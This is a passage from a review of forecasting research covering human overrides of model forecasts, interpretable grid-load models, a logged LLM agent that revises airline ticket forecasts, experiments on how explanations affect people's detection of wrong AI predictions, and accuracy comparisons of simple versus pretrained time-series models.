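Suppose revenue and parcels both stand at 100 today, and both trends depend only on the clothing factor. After the override, the model forecasts that both will reach 141 in a year instead of 110. If the planner had typed 141 over the revenue forecast rather than overriding the factor, the parcel forecast would have stayed at 110, and Amazon might have bought stock that it lacked the staff to ship. The wrong assumption would also have remained in the model, so next month's run would again forecast a return to 10 percent, and she would have to type over it again.

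She can also limit how long the change lasts. If she expects growth to return to 10 percent within five years, she enters a second estimate of 0.095 for a date 60 months ahead.

Replacing the output is still reasonable for an isolated event, such as a one-day closure, that has no bearing on later months or other series. Because the factors are shared, a planner who is wrong about clothing will also distort every related forecast. The case shows that people can correct such a model, but Guha and colleagues do not measure how often their planners' changes improved accuracy.

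### The inflation forecasts of April 2023

Guha and colleagues illustrate the same problem with public data on US consumer prices. They compared five models' forecasts of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, from April 2023, when inflation was high. Gotham and the widely used statistical model Prophet roughly continued the recent trend. Three pretrained networks, Chronos, Moirai-MoE and TimesFM, predicted rises and dips with no obvious source in the data. Moirai-MoE, for example, forecast a sudden upturn after six months. In the team's experience, managers reject forecasts with unexplained swings like these.

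Inflation fell faster than any of the five models predicted, including the simple ones. Professional forecasters did better because they considered what the Federal Reserve was likely to do. On average, those surveyed expected core inflation of about 3 percent in a year's time. When the team entered that figure into Gotham, the model's core forecast moved closer to what happened. Gotham's forecast for clothing prices also changed, although the survey had not asked about clothing, and became less accurate in the short run.

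Gotham's own forecast was no better than the rest, and its advantage here was that it could use the survey. An inaccurate survey would have made the forecast worse just as easily. The example is also a single episode, chosen with hindsight. In tests from 2012 to 2024, the five models were roughly similar in accuracy, and none was best on every price series.

### A load model built for grid operators

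*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* applies similar ideas to a power grid, where a bad correction can affect reliability as well as cost. The researchers, from Stanford and other universities, worked with the grid operator MISO. They hold that control-room staff can adjust a forecast with confidence only if they have a model they can understand intuitively, a clear account of how much each input adds to the forecast, and a range showing how uncertain the forecast is in the current situation.

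Their model adds up five components:

- a slow trend
- regular daily, weekly and yearly patterns
- the effect of load over the past 15 days
- the effect of forecast temperatures
- the effect of public holidays

An operator can see, for example, that an unusually quiet Friday has lowered Saturday's forecast. But the components for recent load and temperature are themselves neural networks, and the one for recent load has about 17,000 parameters, by a rough count from the published settings. The operator can see how much that network contributes to the forecast, but not how it calculated the contribution.

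The additive model applies the same weekday effect at every temperature, so it can't represent a grid on which heat raises load more on working days than at weekends. Adding such interactions could improve accuracy but would make the components harder to read.

The researchers trained the model on hourly data from 2018 to 2020 for 37 utility areas and tested its day-ahead forecasts on the first nine months of 2021.

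| Model | Average error (MW) | Average error (percent) | Error relative to the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule (load 48 hours earlier) | 189.8 | 9.46 | 1.00 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 155.5 | 7.35 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours (similar past days) | 114.3 | 5.76 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | 108.6 | 5.53 | 0.59 |
| Additive model | 78.2 | 4.21 | 0.58 |

The additive model's percentage error was 24 percent lower than that of boosted trees, but the two were almost equal on the relative measure in the last column. The comparison left out MISO's own operational forecast and all competing neural networks, including the strongest deep models. It therefore shows that a readable model can be more accurate than several common methods, but not that a model can be made readable without losing accuracy.

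### Tracing an error to one node

The researchers also forecast load at individual nodes, the points where the high-voltage grid feeds local networks. One utility area had about 100 usable nodes. Splitting the area's forecast among them by their past shares gave an average error of 7.79 MW per node. Forecasting each node directly reduced this to 0.38 MW. Adding up the node forecasts also predicted the whole area's load slightly more accurately than a single forecast did, with an average error of 12.75 MW against 13.09 MW.

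Because the area's forecast is the sum of the node forecasts, its error is the sum of their errors. In one summer week, the study's nodes A and D accounted for much of the large errors on Thursday afternoon and Sunday morning. On Friday around noon, the area's error shrank even though the node errors grew, because D's error had changed direction and cancelled the others. An operator who saw only the total would have thought the forecast was improving.

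This lets the operator correct specific parts of the forecast. After a hurricane, she could set the forecasts for disconnected nodes to zero and leave the rest unchanged. In a lockdown, she could raise the weekday load forecast at residential nodes and lower it at commercial ones, whereas a single adjustment to the total would combine these opposite changes.

These benefits are plausible, but the researchers argued for them from examples and did not measure them. No operator used the system in a trial, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to faster or better adjustments. It is also unknown whether people under pressure would look at forecasts for 100 nodes, though the researchers suggest directing their attention first to the few nodes that most often cause large errors.

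### Can people give a large network new information?

One reply to Amazon's criticism is that people can give a network new knowledge as an input. Some of the pretrained load models described earlier accept future temperatures, and TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, forecasts several related series together. This works for a cold front or a holiday, which an engineer can write as a series of numbers, but a judgment such as "this growth will last" is harder to express that way.

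A planner could instead edit the network's input history, making recent growth steeper in the hope that the forecast will follow. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested how well forecasts respond to such changes. They generated pairs of artificial histories that had the same random noise and differed in only one property, such as the slope of the trend. Because they had written the rule behind each series, they knew how the two futures should differ. They then scored how a network's forecast changed, where 1 means it changed by the right amount, 0 means no relevant change, and a negative score means it changed in the wrong direction.

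The median score across nine pretrained networks and seven properties was 0.46. The scores are relative to a reference that used the rule behind each series, so a score below 1 does not always indicate a flaw in the network. On trend, Chronos-2, Toto and two versions of TimesFM scored between 0.90 and 1.01, so a planner could expect their forecasts to follow a steeper history. Three other networks scored between −0.45 and −0.82, which means a steeper history made their forecasts less steep. No network scored above 0.71 on the speed of an oscillation, the strength of a seasonal pattern or a brief pulse.

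The networks usually contained information about the trend. A linear probe, a simple regression that estimates a property from a network's internal activity, recovered the trend almost perfectly from all three networks that responded in the wrong direction. So an engineer who finds the right trend inside a network can't assume that the forecast is based on it.

In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) report a similar result for Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. They replaced part of its internal activity with activity from series that were about to show sudden bursts. The probe's reading moved as intended, but on average the forecasts were no burstier than when the replacement came from a random series. The random series were not matched to the bursty ones in other respects, so other differences between them could have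 affected the comparison.

### Can people edit the network's internal activity?

It is possible to steer a forecasting network. *time2time* (2025) transfers the average level and spread of internal activity from one series to another to push a forecast towards an outcome such as a rare event. *SteerCast* (2026) compares a network's internal activity when given the real outcome with its activity when given its own prediction, and uses the difference to adjust later forecasts.

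Yang and colleagues also tried direct edits. An edit calculated from the correct change in the forecast reproduced that change almost exactly, but an operator who knew the full correct forecast could simply type it in. When they predicted the edit from the network's internal activity alone, the median score was 0.58, with considerable error in the shape of the forecast. These edits also disturbed other properties, such as how much the forecast varied from step to step, generally more so for forecasts further ahead.

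Researchers are at an early stage of naming the parts of a forecasting network. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) probed for seven concepts, including trends and jumps in level. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) used a second network to break the activity of a 710-million-parameter version of Chronos into 49,152 features, and could give only 17.2 percent of them a label such as "seasonality" or "upward trend".

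Mishra then removed 392 features one at a time, and the forecasts got worse every time. In the largest test, on the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features worsened the forecasts by almost exactly the same amount. This suggests that much of the added error came from replacing the original activity with the second network's approximation, so the results are not strong evidence that each feature matters. An operator could not yet use any of these methods during a shift.

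### Hybrid models and documented revisions

People can also keep the model's readable structure and use AI to help set it up and query it. Guha and colleagues propose that language models could read business documents to suggest which series share a factor. Standard automatic methods had produced factors that nobody could interpret. They also propose that language models could turn a planner's question about 6 percent inflation into the right settings in Gotham. MISO's additive model is another kind of hybrid that uses neural networks in only two of its five components.

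A third approach leaves the large network unchanged and has a language model revise its output. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the travel company Trip.com. TimesFM makes a first forecast from past sales. An agent, a language model that can use software tools, then looks up holidays, past sales and notes on earlier revisions. It can multiply, shift or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days. It can't alter past data or the original forecast, and it must record each change along with its evidence and confidence.

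The record makes the agent's reasoning easy to check. For New Year 2026, the agent noted that sales had been 807.6 on the 2025 holiday and 1,336.5 on the next working day, so it multiplied the forecast by the ratio of the two, about 0.60. (The company rescaled the sales figures before publishing them.) A planner who thought the original forecast already allowed for part of the holiday could reverse that one step.

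The researchers tested the system on ticket sales for one Chinese air route, including the Spring Festival of February 2026.

| Average error (percent) | All 23 days | Nine-day holiday |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 131.1 | 262.8 |
| Prophet, with holiday dates | 82.7 | 156.0 |
| TimesFM, revised by the agent | 22.3 | 32.8 |

The improvement is large, but TimesFM had no information about the holiday. For the festival itself, the agent replaced the forecast with daily sales from the previous year's festival. A fixed rule that copied last year's holiday might have done about as well, but the researchers did not test one. Over a longer period of 126 days, the agent's average error was slightly higher than Prophet's (185.7 tickets against 182.9), although its percentage error was lower.

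The agent's revisions still change only the model's output, so TimesFM will make the same mistake at the next festival. Nothing in the system keeps the ticket forecast consistent with related ones, such as hotel bookings. The notes on earlier revisions are meant to help with repeated mistakes. In a short test, they reduced the error from 8.0 to 5.2 percent in one week but raised it from 12.4 to 13.2 percent in another. The researchers want future versions to ask a person to approve high-impact changes, which would be essential before anyone used such an agent for a safety decision.

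## Do explanations help people notice when a model is wrong?

A planner can correct an adjustable model such as Amazon's only once she suspects that its forecast is wrong. Post-hoc explanations are supposed to help, because an operator who sees why a model expects 31,000 megawatts might notice a bad reason. In most experiments, explanations have not helped much, and sometimes they have made errors harder to catch. They seem to work best when the reader can check them.

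### How SHAP divides up a forecast

SHAP divides the difference between a model's average forecast and today's forecast among the model's inputs. Suppose a load model has only two inputs, whether the day is cold and whether it is a Sunday, and its average forecast is 30,000 MW. Its forecast is 33,000 MW given only that the day is cold, 27,000 MW given only that it is a Sunday, and 31,000 MW given both.

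The effect of cold depends on the order in which the model is given two facts, that the day is cold and that it is a Sunday. Cold adds 3,000 MW to the forecast if it comes first and 4,000 MW if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 3,500 MW. The same calculation assigns Sunday −2,500 MW. The two values add up to 1,000 MW, exactly the gap between the average forecast and the forecast for that day.

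With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give a formula for the contribution of input $i$ that is equivalent to this average:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[f(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-f(B_\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ orders in which the model could receive them. $B_\pi$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in a given order, and $f(B_\pi)$ is the model's forecast from those inputs alone. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, but a method called TreeSHAP computes the exact answer quickly for models made of decision trees.

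### A readable copy of an unreadable model

Some forecasting systems combine such different kinds of models that no single method can explain them. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, worked on one such system, AutoGluon, at AWS Supply Chain, part of Amazon. AutoGluon combines statistical models, neural networks and pretrained models such as Chronos. Permutation importance gave unstable results when they applied it to the whole ensemble, so they trained a surrogate, a second model that imitates the ensemble.

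Zhao and Ma trained AutoGluon on 1,913 days of Walmart sales to forecast the next 28 days. The data had 70 series, each covering one department in one store. They rescaled each series by its own mean and standard deviation so that busy departments would not distort the explanations for quiet ones. They then trained boosted trees to predict AutoGluon's forecasts, not the sales themselves, from inputs a planner would recognise, such as the day of the week and recent sales. They ran TreeSHAP on the trees and converted the contributions back into units sold.

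An explanation of the surrogate is useful only if the surrogate copies the ensemble well. Zhao and Ma give no single figure for this, but their charts show close agreement overall and worse agreement for erratic series. To test whether SHAP could recover a known effect, they also added an artificial price effect to the sales data and retrained the surrogate. SHAP's contributions for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the effect they had added.

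That is a strong result for one simple effect. But correlation ignores scale, so contributions that were all half the right size would still give a correlation of 1. The scales did differ in this test. The test also leaves out interactions between inputs, and it can't show that the surrogate and the ensemble reach similar forecasts for the same reasons.

When the surrogate and the ensemble disagree, the surrogate's contributions no longer add up to the ensemble forecast that the planner sees. Zhao and Ma describe an optional fix that multiplies every contribution by the same factor, which they acknowledge has no theoretical support. Suppose the average forecast is 100, the ensemble forecasts 120 and the surrogate forecasts 95. The surrogate's contributions total −5 but need to total 20, so the factor is −4. A promotion that raised the surrogate's forecast by 10 would then appear to lower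 sales by 40.

### A true account of a wrong forecast

The values in even a perfect SHAP explanation add up to the model's forecast, which may be wrong. Suppose the day in the load example is mild but a broken sensor reports cold. The forecast is far too high, but SHAP still attributes 3,500 MW to cold, which correctly describes what the model did. An operator who has been outside will see the mistake at once, but the explanation gives an operator who has only the screen a plausible reason to believe the wrong number. If a large factory has closed and the model has no input for that, the closure won't appear in the explanation.

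Lukassen and colleagues tested a similar situation with language models instead of people. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now well behind the best models, to write the explanations and to evaluate the forecasts. The explanations put SHAP's contributions into plain English. The forecasts were of one French household's weekly electricity use, a low-stakes setting. To imitate bad data, the researchers made past consumption look too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. They then asked the models whether each forecast was reliable.

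The evaluators caught 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts without the written explanation and 15 percent with it. The language models could have flagged the winter figures as odd, but their explanations presented the misleading contributions as if they made sense. On intact data, the evaluators were right 95 percent of the time without the explanation and 98 percent with it, so testing only on ordinary weeks would not have revealed the harm.

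In another experiment, the evaluators estimated the size of the forecast error, and some received an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.90 on a five-point scale with the wrong explanation and to 3.95 with the right one. Neither explanation detectably changed accuracy. Nobody has repeated these tests with human readers, so it is unknown whether people would respond the same way.

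### Visible workings and unusual apartments

Perhaps people would do better with a model that is readable from the start. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Participants did a commercial task, estimating the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. The predictions for nearly all the apartments were the same for everyone, so only the presentation differed.

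The model valued every bathroom at $350,000, which made its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had the model's help made larger errors than people who had none, and those who could see the coefficients made the largest errors. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

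The model helped people a great deal with ordinary apartments, though they would have done even better by accepting its predictions unchanged. People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow them any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made the error harder to correct for participants who weren't warned. Those who were warned moved further from the model's price, and the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't was no longer significant.

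Being able to read the model's workings did help the researchers, who found its weak spot by looking at the bathroom coefficient. Engineers can check a model in the same way before it goes into service. They have time to work out which inputs would make it fail, whereas its users see one case after another.

### Wrong predictions in medicine

Wrong predictions have done more damage in medical experiments, where decisions concern safety. Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every screen showed the patient's vital signs and lab results. Some also showed an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, some had AI notes that marked relevant data, and some had both. Participants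 rated how concerned they were about each patient.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases without AI. If they rated emergencies three points higher than other cases without AI, a 100 percent loss would remove that gap, and a 120 percent loss would put emergencies 0.6 points below the other cases.

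Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the prediction was wrong and the notes pointed to data that did not support it. Rayo thinks the prediction, a solid red bar, made participants overlook everything else. Participants without AI had found some of the cases with wrong predictions easy.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Experience reduces it but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent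 among very experienced ones.

Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from a model's errors either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percent, apparently in the same study. If that figure is for predictions shown without explanations, adding explanations prevented little of the loss in accuracy.

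In a study in *Nature Medicine*, lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong AI diagnosis lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percent on its own and by 21.1 percent with a machine-written explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation helped them more than the bare diagnosis did. So explanations made lay people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians were harder to mislead. Explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy beyond the bare diagnosis, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

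### When the reader can check the reasoning

The physicians knew enough about skin disease to judge an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the type of task matters too. They gave people either visual puzzles or logic questions from a law-school admission test, and the AI answered six out of ten questions correctly on each. On the puzzles, people who saw a machine-written explanation corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any display. On the logic questions, they corrected 47.5 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the AI's answer. The group with explanations got 72.5 percent of the logic questions right overall, compared with 60 percent for the AI alone.

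This is probably because readers can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question's text, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with anything. Each condition had only 20 people, though. For the logic questions, the paper also reports the same test statistic for errors corrected and for overall accuracy, so one may be a mistake. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

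*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this reliance. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. SHAP doesn't provide this clue, because its contributions add up whether the forecast is right or wrong.

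### Call workers and faulty risk scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often resisted wrong scores from a tool that gave no explanations. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, so their mistakes can leave a child in danger. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that turns hundreds of items of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault set some inputs to zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

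Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30 percent otherwise. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. Cases that should have had the highest-risk label were about equally likely to be investigated regardless of the score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

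Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. Cases with the highest-risk label were "mandatory", so workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with this label and 57 percent of those given it by mistake. They rejected wrong labels more often than right ones, but still followed most of the wrong ones. At lower scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

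Nothing in the study suggests that the workers had discovered the fault. They seem to have overruled bad scores because those scores conflicted with other evidence. They had heard the caller, whose account never entered the model. They could also look up the family's records, which were still correct because the fault affected only the model's copy. They had time to read them, and they had made the same kind of decision for years without a score.

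The laboratory subjects had some of these advantages. The nursing students could see the vital signs, the apartment buyers could see the number of bedrooms, and the experienced radiologists had long practice at reading mammograms. So raw data and practice are not always enough for people to notice that a model is wrong. The call workers also had evidence from a separate source, which a fault in the model's data could not corrupt. In a chemical plant, a gauge that does not feed the model, or a phone call from a colleague standing next to the tank, could provide such evidence.

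This comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies differ in other ways. Most of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong, whereas the medical experiments included badly misleading predictions. The county's workers also knew that the score was only one factor in the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not vary one condition at a time. They are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the model's inputs might have helped workers notice the zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records.

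### Warnings, probabilities and judging first

Researchers have tried at least three alternatives to explaining a prediction, all on lay people.

| What people saw or did | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the case was unusual | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: 800 people, apartment prices | Estimates moved away from the model's bad predictions |
| The AI's probability for each answer | Cohen and colleagues: 20 people per condition, puzzles and logic questions | Most errors corrected on puzzles (37.5 percent), but the differences between displays were not significant |
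| Their own estimate before the model's | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: 1,000 people, apartment prices | Visible coefficients no longer made errors harder to correct, but there was no group that judged second |

The warning has the best support, since the researchers assigned it at random and it worked in a large sample. But they wrote it by hand for apartments they already knew to be odd. An operational system would need software to find such cases, and the drift detectors described earlier either miss many changes or raise many false alarms. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing such a warning separately, before the explanation. Zhao and Ma propose scoring how predictable each series is. By their score, 66 of the 70 store-department series were more predictable than random noise, but only 496 of 3,049 individual products were. Neither team tested its proposal on people.

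A displayed probability comes from the same model as the prediction, so it can be confidently wrong when the inputs are unfamiliar. It can also be hard to judge such a display by average accuracy. If the AI is right with probability $p$, people accept its right answers at rate $a$ and they correct its wrong ones at rate $r$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r.$$

On the puzzles, $p$ was 0.6. People who saw probabilities had $a=0.758$ and $r=0.375$, which gives 60.5 percent. People who saw written explanations had $a=0.842$ and $r=0.162$, which gives 57.0 percent. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 73.9 percent with probabilities and 80.8 percent with explanations. Explanations would then look better on average, although people who read them caught fewer than half as many errors. For a safety decision, one missed error can outweigh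 many small gains, so Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing separately how people perform when the AI does well, struggles and fails.

Making a judgment first is the simplest of the three to introduce, but it doesn't solve the problem on its own. In a further study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. People who had been more confident at the start were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, which protects them from the AI's errors only if their first answer was good. Judging first also takes time. A forecaster working on tomorrow's load usually has that time, but an operator with seven and a half minutes to answer an alarm may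 not. None of these experiments included plant operators, whom researchers have studied separately in control-room simulators.

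## Are complex models more accurate, in ordinary and in unprecedented conditions?

People usually accept large models for their accuracy, even though the models are hard to correct and explanations rarely help people notice a wrong forecast. In ordinary conditions, complex models often forecast better than simple ones, but the margin depends heavily on the data and on how well researchers set up the simpler model. Most of the evidence on unprecedented conditions comes from weather forecasting, where researchers reached opposite conclusions within a year.

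### Many models can fit the same data about equally well

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions...* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as the best opaque one when each input has a clear meaning, such as a patient's age or a sensor's temperature. In her view, people therefore often give up interpretability without gaining accuracy. Her claim does not cover inputs such as the pixels of an image.

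Part of her argument is about how many good models exist. Let $L(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the most accurate model in a large family $F$. The near-equal models are those whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

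Suppose two weather stations near a city always agree to within half a degree. One load model adds 100 MW for each degree at station A. Another adds 50 MW for each degree at A and 50 MW for each degree at B. Their forecasts never differ by more than 25 MW, so they are about equally accurate on past data, and an engineer might as well choose the model with one input. But if the sensor at A breaks and reads 20 degrees too high, the one-input model's forecast will be 2,000 MW too high and the other's 1,000 MW too high. Models that were equally accurate in the past can differ widely after a change, and the simpler one is not always safer.

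Rudin's argument makes it likely, but not certain, that an accurate readable model exists, and someone still has to find it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a test on nearly 100 datasets from areas such as pricing, bankruptcy and medical diagnosis. On almost 70 percent of them, a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy. This supports Rudin, but on the other 30 percent or so, switching to a more explainable model reduced accuracy. The models sorted cases into categories, which is different from forecasting a quantity over time.

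In *Decoding human behavior with big data*, Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022) reviewed predictions of what people will do. They found that complex algorithms were not consistently more accurate than rules of thumb, and were less accurate in some cases, such as predicting election results. They suggest that social situations are less stable than games such as chess, where AI excels. Google Flu Trends, which was less accurate than a rule that repeated last week's figure, fits this pattern. Katsikopoulos and Canellas don't dispute deep learning's success in engineering problems such as processing images and speech.

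### What the forecasting competitions found

For a long time, the forecasting evidence favoured simple methods. Green and Armstrong, in *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), found 32 papers that compared simple and complex methods. None favoured complexity on balance, and in the 25 that gave figures, complexity raised forecast error by 27 percent on average. They counted a method as simple if the people using the forecast could understand it.

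The ranking of simple and complex methods later changed in the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s. The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won, and the runner-up used boosted trees to weight the forecasts of several statistical methods. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing.

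Two years later, in the M5 competition on Walmart's sales, boosted trees dominated. The winner averaged several such models, and its error was about 22 percent lower than that of the best benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. Boosted trees probably did well because M5 had data on prices, holidays and thousands of related products, so one model could learn from all of them at once. Even so, only 7.5 percent of the 5,507 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. Both competitions tested average accuracy in largely commercial settings, and neither concerned safety decisions.

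### Pretrained models by domain

Pretrained neural networks now lead the public rankings. Jain and Sen (2026) of Google report in *TimesFM-3* that their model ranked first among pretrained models on three benchmarks. Another developer's results agree for one of these, fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) placed sixth of 29 methods there, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0. It is a general model for tables of data, and its developers had not tuned it for time series.

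An average over 100 tasks can hide large differences between domains. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared six slightly older pretrained models with four conventional methods on 30 datasets. The conventional methods were boosted trees, exponential smoothing, ARIMA (a statistical model built from recent values and recent errors) and a seasonal rule that repeats the last day, week or year. For nine of the datasets, the table gives the errors of the best pretrained model and the best conventional method, each divided by the seasonal rule's average error on the training data.

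| Series | Best pretrained model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand, half-hourly | 0.337 | 0.740 (boosted trees) |
| Electricity consumption, hourly | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal rule) |
| Road traffic, hourly | 0.429 | 0.698 (seasonal rule) |
| Supermarket sales, weekly | 0.227 | 0.232 (ARIMA) |
| River flow, daily | 1.117 | 1.105 (exponential smoothing) |
| Wind-farm output, every minute | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) |
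| Solar output, every 10 minutes | 1.339 | 1.133 (seasonal rule) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal rule) |
| Hospital patients, monthly | 1.218 | 0.831 (exponential smoothing) |

The pretrained models were more accurate than the conventional methods on 18 of the 30 datasets when the conventional methods had all the training data. They tended to do well on long series with a strong daily cycle. On smooth series, where each value is close to the one before, simple extrapolation was hard to improve on.

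However, the comparison put the conventional methods at a disadvantage. To save time, Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most the latest 200 readings, about four days of half-hourly demand. They also capped the seasonal cycle at 24 readings, or half a day. Chronos-Bolt, which performed best on Australian demand, could use the previous six weeks.

The choice of data and inputs can reverse which model is more accurate, as two tests on pedestrian counts in Melbourne show. In Jerome and Simon's test, Chronos-Bolt had less than a third of the error of boosted trees (0.381 against 1.291). Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, with errors of 1.47 for Chronos-Bolt and 1.00 for boosted trees. But they gave Chronos-Bolt only the previous three days, too short a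 period to reveal a weekly pattern, while the trees had inputs the researchers designed for the task. Jerome and Simon averaged many sensors into one smoother series and let Chronos-Bolt use 12 weeks of it.

Widener and colleagues also found that boosted trees did far better on power consumption measured every minute (0.84 against 2.33), though they tested only one such series. Their trees had 100,000 to 300,000 parameters, so they were simple only compared with a network with 47.7 million parameters.

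A pretrained model is most useful where there is little local data, as at a new substation. Ten of Jerome and Simon's datasets were seasonal and had fewer than 700 training readings. On all ten, a pretrained model was the best choice while less than a fifth of the history was available, often because there was too little data to fit anything else. As the history grew, conventional methods overtook it on five of the ten. Training the pretrained models further on such short series often raised their error, by up to 52 percent.

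### When test data leak into training

A benchmark is fair only if its data are new to the model. This condition often fails because developers take training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) found that a set of hourly traffic data appears both in the training data of the original TimesFM and in the benchmark its developers reported. Of the 401 datasets the paper traced across 22 pretrained models, only about 6 percent had never appeared in any model's training data. Leakage can also be indirect, since a model trained on one city's electricity load during a lockdown has some information about every other city's load in the same weeks.

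Leakage does not always inflate scores by much. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, matched 299 stretches of daily rainfall, value by value, to the released training files of Chronos. Chronos forecast these slightly worse than rainfall from the same years at gauges in the same network that were not in the files, partly because the rainfall in the files was harder to predict. After adjusting for that, the researchers put any advantage from leakage below 5.2 percent of the model's error score, or 5.7 percent if they treated nearby gauges as a group.

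They also inserted copies of series into the training data of several models. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to forecast the copied series noticeably better, whereas Chronos had probably been trained on each day of the original rainfall data about once. The estimate covers one model family and one kind of data, so it can't show that public leaderboard scores in general are unaffected by test data appearing in training.

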